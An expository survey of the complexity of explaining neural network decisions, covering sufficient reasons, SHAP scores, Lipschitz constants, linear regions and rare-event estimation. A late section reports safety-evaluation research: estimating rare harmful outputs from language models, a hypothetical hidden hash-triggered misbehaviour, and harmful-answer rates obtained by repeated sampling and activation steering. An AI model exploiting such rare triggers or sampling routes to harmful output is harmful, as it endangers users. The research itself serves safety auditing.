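A real-valued input has too many values to try. For such inputs, the 2024 paper by Bassan and colleagues lists local necessity in multilayer networks as NP-complete. The problem is hard even though only one number varies, because a deep network can convert a single real number into many binary digits. Varying that number can then amount to trying every truth assignment of a formula.

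Necessity is also a demanding condition. In a network with many inputs, it is quite possible that no single change reverses a decision, in which case no input is necessary. A fuller explanation requires finding sufficient reasons.

### Finding a small sufficient reason

A simple procedure finds a minimal sufficient reason. It starts with all the inputs and goes through them in some order, removing each one if the remaining set still forces the decision. For a ReLU network, each check is a verification problem, so with n inputs the procedure makes n calls to a verifier.

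The result is minimal, but it need not be the smallest possible. Suppose a, b, c and d are all 0 and T = 14. If the procedure tries to remove b and c first, it ends with {a, d}. If it tries to remove a, d and b first, it ends with the smaller set {c}. Finding the smallest set for a general ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so polynomially many verifier calls are presumably not enough.

Part of the difficulty is the number of candidates. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs 1 when at least half of its n inputs are 1. If all the inputs are 1, any half of them is a minimal sufficient reason. There are 184,756 such reasons with 20 inputs and about 10^29 with 100. In this example they all have the same size, so each is also a smallest sufficient reason, but in general their sizes differ.

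For decision trees, the search can be hard even when each check is easy. A decision tree tests one input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a decision. For a given setting, every path to the opposite decision requires some inputs to change, and a sufficient reason must fix at least one of those inputs for each path. Finding the smallest set that does this is an instance of the Hitting Set problem, which is NP-complete. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that every instance of Hitting Set arises from some decision tree in this way. They also show that checking whether a single input is relevant is still easy for trees, with an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of inputs times the square of the tree's size.

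For a ReLU network, deciding whether an input is relevant is as hard as finding the smallest reason. Huang and colleagues showed that if a set S is sufficient but stops being sufficient when input i is removed, then every minimal reason inside S contains i, so i is relevant. Input i is therefore relevant exactly when some set containing it forces the decision whatever values the other inputs take, but no longer does so without i. This condition puts the problem in Σ₂ᵖ. The problem is also complete for that class, so deciding whether an input is redundant, meaning not relevant, is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

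A smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a threshold unit because each input affects the sum independently. With T = 14, the unit outputs 1 when 6a + 10b + 18c + d is at least 29. If all the inputs are 0, the sum can rise by up to 28 without changing the output. Inputs are freed in order of how much they could add, starting with the smallest. Freeing d, a and b adds at most 17, but freeing c as well could add 35. Fixing c at 0 is therefore enough to guarantee the output, so {c} is a smallest sufficient reason. However, checking whether an input is redundant for a single decision is coNP-complete even for threshold units. When all the inputs are 1, d is relevant exactly when some subset of 3, 5 and 9 (half the weights of a, b and c) adds up to T, so the problem is again Subset Sum.

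The ranking method also works for neural additive models, which pass each input through its own small network and add up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) first uses a verifier on each small network to bound how far its input could push the total towards the opposite decision, just tightly enough to rank the inputs. A binary search along the ranking then finds how many inputs can vary freely, so the number of verifier calls after this preprocessing is logarithmic in the number of inputs. This method finds a smallest sufficient reason, whereas the removal procedure uses a linear number of calls and guarantees only a minimal one.

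This advantage depends on keeping the inputs separate. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again when each component of the sum can read several inputs, even with some constant limit on the number of inputs per component. The components can then share inputs, so one can't work out the worst case for each component separately and add up the results.

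They found two ways to avoid this. One is to require that the components overlap very little. The other is to use a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which the free inputs can take different values in different components. In their example, two components share a free input. When it is 0, they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the fixed inputs are sufficient. Under the stricter definition, the free input can be 0 in the first component and 1 in the second, which makes the total −4, so the fixed inputs are not sufficient.

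Every set that passes the stricter test is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the smallest set that passes may be larger than the smallest sufficient set. On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues still obtained smaller explanations than the removal procedure did, often in less time. Their models were also more accurate than additive models without interactions.

### The unique reason that covers all settings

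A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output whatever values those inputs take. Only one such set is minimal, so finding the smallest one need not be harder than the local search.

Let D be the set of inputs that matter somewhere. More precisely, an input i is in D if there are two settings that differ only in i and give different outputs. D has two properties:

1. Every global sufficient reason contains all of D. Take an input i in D and the two settings that differ only in i. A set that leaves out i has the same values in both settings, but the outputs differ, so those values do not determine the output.
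2. D is itself a global sufficient reason. Take any two settings that agree on D, and turn one into the other by changing one input at a time. Every step changes an input outside D, so the output stays the same throughout.

D is therefore the only minimal global sufficient reason, and also the smallest. Bassan and colleagues proved uniqueness slightly differently, by showing that the inputs shared by any two global sufficient reasons also form a global sufficient reason. For the unit with T = 14, D contains all four inputs. For T = 13, D is {b, c}.

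Applied globally, the removal procedure therefore ends with D regardless of the order in which it considers the inputs. Each input can even be tested separately. The test for input i uses two copies of the network, with i set to 0 in one and 1 in the other and all other inputs the same in both. A verifier then checks whether the two outputs can differ. Testing n inputs takes n calls to the verifier, which can run in parallel because none depends on another's result. Each call may still take exponential time.

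Uniqueness also lowers the complexity class. One can refute the claim that the output depends on at most k inputs by naming k + 1 inputs and, for each, two settings that differ only in that input and give different outputs. The problem is therefore in coNP, one level below the local version. The local question begins with "there is a set such that", which is unnecessary here because D is the only set worth considering.

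Deciding whether a threshold unit depends on at most a given number of its inputs is also coNP-hard, again because of Subset Sum. Suppose a unit has n inputs with positive integer weights and an extra input d with weight 1, and outputs 1 when the total weight of the inputs set to 1 exceeds T. If some subset of the n weights adds up to T, set the inputs in that subset to 1 and the rest of the n inputs to 0. The unit then outputs 1 if d = 1 and 0 if d = 0, so d matters. With d = 1, changing any input in the subset to 0 changes the output to 0. With d = 0, changing any of the other n inputs to 1 changes the output to 1. So all n + 1 inputs matter. If no subset adds up to T, d doesn't matter, and the unit depends on at most n inputs. Deciding whether the unit depends on at most n inputs therefore decides whether no subset adds up to T.

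The table gives the classification by Bassan and colleagues, which includes earlier local results by Barceló and colleagues and others.

| Question | Threshold unit, one decision | Threshold unit, all settings | ReLU network, one decision | ReLU network, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given set sufficient? | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k inputs? | P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
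| Is a given input redundant? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is a given input necessary? | P | P | P | coNP-complete |

For sufficiency and redundancy, adding hidden layers makes the local questions harder but leaves the global ones in the same class. The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find locally for threshold units but globally for ReLU networks. This reversal assumes, as is standard, that the classes in the table are different. It applies only to decision problems, since counting how many completions preserve a decision is #P-complete in all four columns.

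Global necessity is much stronger than membership of D, because it requires that changing the input reverses the output for every setting of the other inputs, as in a network that computes whether the number of ones in its input is odd. The hardness proof takes a formula and adds one new input, so that the network outputs 1 when the formula is true and the new input is 1. The new input is globally necessary exactly when the formula is true under every assignment, which is coNP-complete to decide.

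### Useful inputs

Capdevielle and Cifuentes call the inputs in D useful and prove that an input is useful exactly when it is relevant to at least one decision. The forward direction is immediate, because a useful input is necessary in some setting and a necessary input is always relevant.

For the other direction, suppose that i belongs to a minimal sufficient reason S for a setting x. Because S is minimal, S without i is not sufficient, so some setting y agrees with x on the rest of S but gives a different output. Changing input i in y to its value in x produces a setting that agrees with x on all of S and therefore gives the same output as x. Changing i alone has changed the output, so i is useful.

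Deciding whether an input is relevant to a particular decision of a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but deciding whether it is relevant to at least one decision is only NP-complete. A verifier can therefore rule out some inputs for all decisions before searching for the reasons behind a single one.

Deciding whether an input is useful is also closely related to deciding whether two models are equivalent. An input is not useful if fixing it at 0 gives the same function as fixing it at 1. Conversely, one can combine two models into a larger one with a new input that selects between them. This new input is useful exactly when the two models give different outputs somewhere. Both problems are easy for decision trees.

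To rank useful inputs, Capdevielle and Cifuentes count the settings in which each one is necessary. In the unit with T = 14, inputs b and c are each necessary in 6 of the 16 settings, although their weights are 10 and 18. Inputs a and d are each necessary in 2, although their weights are 6 and 1. For a decision tree with 0/1 inputs, an exact count takes time proportional to the square of the tree's size.

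They tried this score on decision trees trained on three public datasets, and compared its rankings with those of SHAP, a popular method for scoring inputs. On average, the two methods shared between 2.7 and 3 of their top three inputs. On a dataset for predicting income, however, SHAP always ranked family relationship first, while the usefulness score ranked capital gains first. The usefulness score gives equal weight to every possible combination of input values, including combinations that no real person has.

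### Restricting the inputs to realistic data

The same objection applies to sufficient reasons. Suppose a model distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and a few pixels are enough to identify a zero among real images of the two digits. Those pixels may still not be a sufficient reason, because filling in the other pixels differently, perhaps with noise or part of a cat photo, could make the model answer "one". An explanation has to include more pixels to rule out such images, and it may reveal little about how the model treats digits.

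*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) therefore adds a second model that classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic. A set of input features is then sufficient if every completion classified as realistic leads to the same decision. Because fewer completions have to be checked, every ordinary sufficient reason still qualifies, and smaller ones may too.

Finding a minimal sufficient reason for a decision tree normally takes polynomial time, but it becomes NP-hard when the second model is a neural network. Suppose the tree reads only input d, which is 1 in the present setting. A set without d is then sufficient exactly when the second model accepts no completion with d = 0. Checking this is a verification problem for the second model, however simple the tree is. Amir and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of explanation types, the difficulty of explaining the second model determines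 the overall difficulty. The second model is likely to be the more complicated of the two, because recognising realistic images is usually harder than telling zeros from ones.

One could also try to build a single model that both classifies inputs and recognises unrealistic ones. Amir and colleagues show that, assuming P ≠ NP, neural networks and decision trees are expressive enough to combine separate models for these two tasks into one model of the same kind, but linear classifiers are not.

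If the inputs are restricted, the minimal global sufficient reason is also no longer guaranteed to be unique, because the uniqueness proof changes one input at a time and may pass through unrealistic settings. Suppose two inputs always have the same value in real data, and a network copies the first to its output. On realistic data, either input alone determines the output, so there are two minimal global sufficient reasons. Neither input can change without the other, so D is empty. Over all possible settings, the network depends only on the first input, but on real data its outputs would be the same if it copied the second.

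A simpler restriction lets the free inputs vary only within a fixed distance of their present values. Bassan and colleagues and Refaeli and colleagues both do this in their 2026 papers on additive models. If the limit applies to each input separately, it consists of linear inequalities, which verifiers accept directly. But a set that is sufficient within a small distance may not be sufficient further away, and the neighbourhood can still contain unrealistic inputs. The risk with a learned model of realistic data is that it may wrongly reject a real input, which a sufficiency check will then ignore even if it is a counterexample.

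## Measuring how strongly an output depends on its inputs

An exact test of dependence does not distinguish an input that affects the output in one case in a billion from an input that affects it in half of all cases. To distinguish them, one can measure how often the decision stays the same when some inputs vary, each input's share of the credit for an output, or the maximum rate at which the output can change. All three are hard to compute exactly, but random sampling estimates the first two well and the third badly.

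### The share of completions that keep a decision

Fix a set S of inputs at their present values and let the others vary. The completion count, as Bassan and colleagues define it, is a proportion:

c(S) = (completions that keep the decision) / 2^(number of free inputs)

A set S is a sufficient reason exactly when c(S) = 1. The earlier threshold unit with T = 14 outputs 1 when b and c are both 1 and at least one of a and d is 1. If all four inputs are 1, fixing b and c leaves four completions, three of which keep the output at 1, so the share is 3/4. Fixing only c gives 3/8, and fixing nothing gives 3/16.

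The global version is the probability that two random settings that agree on S give the same output. For S = {b, c}, it is 29/32. The outputs can differ only when b and c are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and even then they agree with probability 5/8. So b and c nearly determine the output, although each of the four inputs affects it for some setting of the others.

Computing the share exactly is #P-complete even for a threshold unit, but, as with Subset Sum, only when the weights can have many digits. If the weights are small integers, one can compute it quickly by going through the inputs in turn and keeping a table of how many settings produce each possible sum, but this method no longer works when the network has hidden layers.

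### Fixing a decision with high probability

Sufficient reasons are often large because they must guarantee the decision under every completion, however unusual. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) relaxes this requirement by calling a set δ-relevant if at least a share δ of its completions leaves the decision unchanged. In the example, b and c form a 0.75-relevant set.

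This tolerance makes small sets harder to find in the worst case. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ that is at least 1/2 and less than 1. PP contains the problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible completions lead to a "yes". NP^PP contains the problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time using an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any PP question in one step. Here the short proof is the set itself, and the oracle checks whether at least a fraction δ of its completions leave the output unchanged.

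With δ = 1 the problem is only Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of certainty without the counting needed to refute a claim of 99%. By Toda's theorem, a PP oracle is enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so the problem with δ < 1 is at least as hard as with δ = 1 and presumably harder.

Unlike a sufficient reason, a δ-relevant set can lose its defining property when inputs are added to it. Suppose a, b and c are 1 and d is 0. Fixing b and c keeps the output at 1 in three of the four completions. If d is also fixed at 0, the output equals a, so it is 1 in only half of the completions. The procedure that removes inputs one at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller δ-relevant one.

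The problem also stays hard if the set may be somewhat larger than necessary. Let d now stand for the number of inputs. The set of all inputs is always δ-relevant and is at most d times as large as the smallest δ-relevant set. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any fixed α > 0. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000.

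*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. For a formula with 100 variables and δ = 0.99, the proof replaces each variable with the AND of 14 new inputs, then adds a million further inputs. The resulting function outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all the further inputs are 1. Every input is currently set to 1.

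- If the formula has a satisfying assignment, fix the 14 inputs of each variable that the assignment makes true. Each remaining variable is false unless 14 random inputs all happen to be 1. The chance that any of them fails to be false is at most 100/2^14, or about 0.6%. So at most 1,400 fixed inputs are enough.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is 1 only when all the further inputs are 1. Leaving even one of them free cuts the probability to 1/2, so all million must be fixed.

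An algorithm that never overestimated by a factor of 700 would therefore decide satisfiability. Adding more of the extra inputs brings the factor closer to d. ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size can compute these functions, so the result also applies to them.

Macdonald and colleagues then use a heuristic that gives each input a relevance score between 0 and 1, instead of keeping it or leaving it out. The heuristic treats the values in each layer as Gaussian to estimate the mean and variance of the output, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. On two image datasets, the heuristic outperformed established methods, particularly for small explanations, but it can't guarantee that an explanation is close to the smallest possible.

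### Dividing the credit among the inputs

SHAP scores come from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the expected output when the inputs in S keep their present values and the others are drawn at random. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, define the score of input i, out of n inputs, as

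SHAP(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The weights have a simple meaning. Reveal the inputs' present values one at a time in a random order, and record how much the expected output moves when input i is revealed. The score is the average movement over all orders.

Suppose a function of two 0/1 inputs, x₁ and x₂, outputs 0 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Both inputs are now 1, so the output is 1. Random inputs take each value with probability 1/2.

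| Inputs revealed | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1 |
| both | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it moves the expectation by −1/4, and x₂ then moves it by +1/2. If x₂ comes first, it moves the expectation by +1/4, and x₁ then leaves it unchanged. The averages over the two orders are −1/8 for x₁ and 3/8 for x₂.

Input x₁ is redundant here, because the only minimal sufficient reason is {x₂}. Its SHAP score is still not zero, since x₁ = 1 makes an output of 1 less likely when x₂ is unknown. An input can therefore have a nonzero SHAP score without belonging to any minimal sufficient reason for the decision.

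The two scores add up to 1/4, which is the actual output minus the average output. This holds for every function, because the movements in any one order add up to that difference. It also makes exact scores hard to compute. Given all the scores, we can find the model's average output by running the model once and subtracting the sum of the scores from the result. For a yes-or-no model with n binary inputs, the average times 2^n is the number of input combinations that the model accepts. Arenas and colleagues conclude that, under a mild condition, computing SHAP scores is at least as hard as counting these accepted combinations.

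SHAP scores are easy to compute for a unit that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs are independent, each input's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that when a single unit applies a sigmoid to this sum, its average output and its SHAP scores are both #P-hard to compute, even if the inputs are independent fair coin tosses.

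This is because a steep sigmoid can closely approximate a threshold unit. A threshold unit with n binary inputs, integer weights and an integer threshold t outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least t, and 0 otherwise. If we subtract t − 1/2 from the sum, multiply the result by 2n + 2 and apply the sigmoid, the sigmoid's input is at least n + 1 away from zero, so its output is within e^−(n+1) of the threshold unit's output. Over all 2^n input settings, these errors add up to less than 1/2. Multiplying the sigmoid's average output by 2^n and rounding to the nearest whole number therefore gives the exact number of settings for which the threshold unit outputs 1, which is #P-complete to compute.

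Decision trees have a polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP values when the inputs are independent. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives one for sufficiently narrow neural networks whose weights and activations take only two values. For neural networks in general, the problem is NP-hard.

SHAP scores can also be harder to approximate than counts. Arenas and colleagues studied formulas that are an OR of several ANDs. A known randomised algorithm estimates the number of satisfying assignments of such a formula to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for the SHAP scores, and no polynomial-time randomised algorithm can reliably determine which of two inputs has the higher score. A score is built from differences between averages, and a difference can be tiny compared with the averages, so a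 small percentage error in each average can exceed the difference.

### The largest rate of change

The Lipschitz constant measures the worst case instead of an average. It is the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it:

L(f) = sup |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs of different inputs x and y.

The constant depends on how one measures distance. With Euclidean distance, the constant for a ReLU network is the length of the longest vector of slopes in any linear region. The network that computes the larger of two inputs has slopes (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its constant is 1.

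Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a vector gives a quick upper bound. For the same network, the factors are 1.85 and 1.73, which gives a bound of 3.2. This is too high because it ignores which units can be on together. Allowing for that means searching through the activation patterns. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that finding the exact constant is NP-hard for 2-layer networks with Euclidean distance. Froese and colleagues extend this result to all L_p distances, including the sum of the changes in each input (p = 1) and the largest single change (p = ∞). They also find an exception for p = 1 in networks whose weights make the output a convex function of the input.

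For networks with three or more layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard, as Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020. A simple illustration uses the 2-layer network that encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. For inputs between 0 and 1, its output reaches m/3 if all the clauses can be true together, and otherwise never exceeds (m − 1)/3. Subtracting m/3 − 1/6 from the output and applying one more ReLU gives a network that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1/6 somewhere if it is satisfiable. The new network's Lipschitz constant on these inputs is therefore zero in the first case and positive in the second, so an estimate correct within any fixed factor would be enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

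### What random sampling can do

Estimating a completion share takes nothing more than random completions and a count of how many keep the decision. Let p be the true share and p̂ the share among N independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, the right side must be at most 0.01, so N must be at least ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so a network with a million inputs needs no more samples than one with ten, although each run takes more computation.

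The same method works for SHAP. One draws a random order and random values for the unrevealed inputs, then runs the network with and without input i revealed. For a yes-or-no model, the difference lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide, so the same accuracy takes four times as many samples, about 106,000. Sampling is much less useful for the Lipschitz constant, because sampled slopes give only a lower bound and the steepest region may be too small for any sample to land in.

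This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern exact answers. With 100 free inputs there are about 1.3 × 10^30 completions, so an error of 0.01 in the share is an error of about 10^28 in the count. The PP-hard cases are those where the share is extremely close to the threshold δ. Distinguishing a share of 1/2 from one that is 2^−100 higher takes on the order of 2^200 samples. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that such distinctions rarely matter in practice. If either answer is acceptable for shares within some fixed margin below δ, sampling can replace the PP oracle. But sampling checks only one candidate set at a time, and Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the smallest set remains as hard to approximate even with this margin.

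Sampling also can't prove that an event never happens. If an event is absent from 26,500 samples, one can be 99% confident that its probability is below about 1 in 5,750. But an event with probability one in a million would be absent from that many samples 97% of the time. Events this rare still matter in widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a one-in-a-million failure would occur 2,500 times a day.

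For rare events, the useful measure of accuracy is relative error. Estimating an event's probability p to within about 10% takes around 100 occurrences, and so around 100/p samples, which is 10 million when p is 10^−5. No general method can avoid heavy computation for every network, because estimating every probability within a factor of two would require distinguishing zero from positive probabilities, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Methods that need less computation have to exploit some structure in the network or the event.

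### Estimating very rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They asked how often a particular token (a word or part of one) gets the highest score, given an exact description of how inputs are generated. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true values.

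They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that produces the rare token more often, then corrects for this by weighting each occurrence. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original one, it counts as 1/1,000 of an occurrence. Activation extrapolation doesn't need any input that produces the token. It records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and estimates how much of that distribution would produce the token.

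Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's tests, but it fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. In their example, a network misbehaves only when the SHA-256 cryptographic hash of its input has one particular value. Searching for such an input is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of 2^−256 for the probability of misbehavior.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same benchmark and judged importance sampling less favourably. For the rarest tokens, it often found no triggering input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be available in real use. Their main extrapolation method avoids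 zeros by splitting each recorded activation in two and recombining parts from different inputs. This assumes that the parts are independent, and the estimates tend to be too high.

Parulekar and Liu's own method uses splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of simulated activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If five steps each keep a tenth of the population, the estimated probability is 10^−5. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that such an estimate takes roughly 10^5 samples, compared with 10^7 for plain sampling. On the benchmark, splitting was less biased than extrapolation, but some of its estimates were far too low because real activations did not follow the assumed distribution. Which method ranks first depends on the penalty for underestimating. For a safety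 audit, overestimates may be preferable to underestimates.

A language model usually picks its words at random, so a single fixed prompt can also produce rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once when it sampled 10,000 answers per request. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up over this many answers. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests.

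Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They sampled from an unsafe version of each model, made by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked the method against 10,000 plain samples per request, which can't confirm estimates much below 10^−4. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt can't be relied on for another. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also reweights whole responses, but finds the rare ones by repeatedly rewriting part of a completion.

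Liu and colleagues use the model unaltered. Their method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It then copies responses in groups that have few and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but how much it varies between runs depends heavily on the grouping.

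In a test estimating the probability of a toxic story, plain sampling with about a million samples gave 1.24 × 10^−5. The new method used 14,336 samples per run, and its best versions averaged 1.25 to 1.29 × 10^−5 over 40 runs. The estimates are less certain than this agreement suggests. The reference value comes from about 13 toxic stories, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter, and single runs varied by about 2 × 10^−5, more than the probability being estimated. At best, the method was as accurate as plain sampling with a little over twice as many samples, and with poor groupings it was less accurate than plain sampling.

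The new method does have an advantage when the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples to estimate the new probability. Two methods that had aimed their samples at the original event gave estimates of only about 40% of the new probability, while the best versions of the new method were within a few percent of it.

### Estimates without samples

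Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, run no inputs through the network. Like the heuristic of Macdonald and colleagues, their method starts from the mean and variance of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn. It also tracks covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution.

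Tests of the method used ReLU networks of width 256 with random weights. With four hidden layers and the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 2 × 10^−6. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always give an estimate of zero. The method's advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at estimating ordinary averages.

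The guarantees apply only to networks with random weights. Training gives the weights structure that the calculation doesn't account for, and Wu and colleagues suggest that future methods may need the record of a network's training to identify it. This is difficult even for the very small trained models in *AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center. One has 432 parameters, and the researchers write that matching random sampling on it by analysing its weights would be a major breakthrough.

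## How depth, width and input dimension change the difficulty

A network with few inputs and few layers has few linear regions, so listing the regions and solving a linear program in each gives exact answers. The network's shape affects how quickly this method becomes infeasible, and for most questions no known method does much better.

### Listing the linear regions

A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten ReLU units has 2^10 = 1,024 conceivable activation patterns, but at most 56 of them occupy a region. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, where its weighted sum z is 0, so the ten lines cut the plane into the regions. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, which divide it into at most k segments, and each segment cuts one existing piece in two. The total is therefore at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 56. Three lines can make seven regions,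 but the earlier network that computes the larger of two inputs has only four because h₂ and h₃ switch along the same line.

With d inputs, each unit switches along a hyperplane, the d-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. The n units divide the input space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. For fixed d, this bound grows like n^d.

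Each additional hidden layer can multiply the number of regions. Inside one region of the first hidden layer, every second-layer unit computes its z as a linear function of the network's inputs, so the second layer also cuts the region along hyperplanes. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that works through the layers this way, storing the inequalities that bound each region and the linear formula that holds inside it. A network with L layers has L − 1 hidden ones, so the number of regions is at most of order n^((L−1)d). The table gives the upper bound for hidden layers of 100 units.

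| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 10,201 | 1.0 × 10^6 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 2.6 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10^7 | 6.3 × 10^15 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^39 |
| 100 or more | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 2.0 × 10^90 |

Solving one linear program for each of 6.3 × 10^15 regions would take about 200 years at a million programs per second. A particular network may have far fewer regions than the upper bound, but its depth, width and input dimension don't guarantee this.

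A complete list of regions answers most of the questions so far about real-valued inputs. The largest output is the largest value found by the linear programs, and the Lipschitz constant comes from the longest vector of slopes. The output depends on an input exactly when the slope for that input is nonzero in at least one region. These computations take polynomial time when the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. But the exponent depends on both numbers, so the method shows that these problems are in XP, but not that they are in FPT.

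### Encoding a clique in a few inputs

Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm with the input dimension d as the parameter can decide whether a network's output is ever positive. With L layers the problem is W[L−1]-hard, so it is W[1]-hard even with one hidden layer (L = 2).

The proof for one hidden layer reduces from Multicoloured Clique. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose vertices each have one of k colours contains k mutually adjacent vertices, one of each colour. It is W[1]-hard with k as the parameter. The number of inputs must depend on k alone, so the proof cannot use one input per variable, as the earlier encoding of 3-SAT did. Instead, the network has exactly k inputs however large the graph is, and the value of each input selects a vertex of one colour.

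Vertices get whole-number labels chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. The smallest such labels are 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21. (Plain counting would not work, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.) The output is a sum of two types of term, each between 0 and 1:

- For each colour, one term is a row of narrow spikes. It is 1 when that colour's input equals the label of one of its vertices, and 0 when the input is 1/8 or more away from all of them.
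- For each pair of colours, one term is 1 when the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the labels at the ends of an edge, and 0 when it is 1/4 or more away from every such sum.

Each spike takes three ReLU units. The edge terms use sums because a unit in the first hidden layer receives only a weighted sum of the inputs, and the labels are chosen so that the sum still identifies the pair.

Suppose there are three colours, with labels 1 and 2 for the red vertices, 4 and 8 for the green, and 13 and 21 for the blue. If vertices 1, 4 and 13 are all adjacent to one another, the input (1, 4, 13) makes all six terms equal to 1, so the output is 6. If the graph has no such triple, at least one term is 0 at every input, including inputs between the labels, so the output never exceeds 5. This is because when every colour term is positive, each coordinate lies within 1/8 of a label, so each sum of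 two coordinates lies within 1/4 of the sum of two labels, and the edge term is positive only if those two vertices are adjacent. In general, subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 gives a network whose output is positive somewhere exactly when the clique exists.

Extra layers lead to higher levels of the W-hierarchy because each one adds another round of ANDs or ORs to the conditions a network can evaluate. For example, a network with two hidden layers can encode Dominating Set, the W[2]-complete problem described earlier. The network's k inputs again specify k vertices, and the first hidden layer turns these numbers into an on-or-off signal for every vertex. The second hidden layer computes, for each vertex, whether it or one of its neighbours is one of the k, and the output is positive only if this is true for every vertex.

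The clique encoding is also the basis for the claim that listing regions is essentially the best possible method, meaning that for any fixed number of layers, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d. As explained earlier, this claim now needs a new premise.

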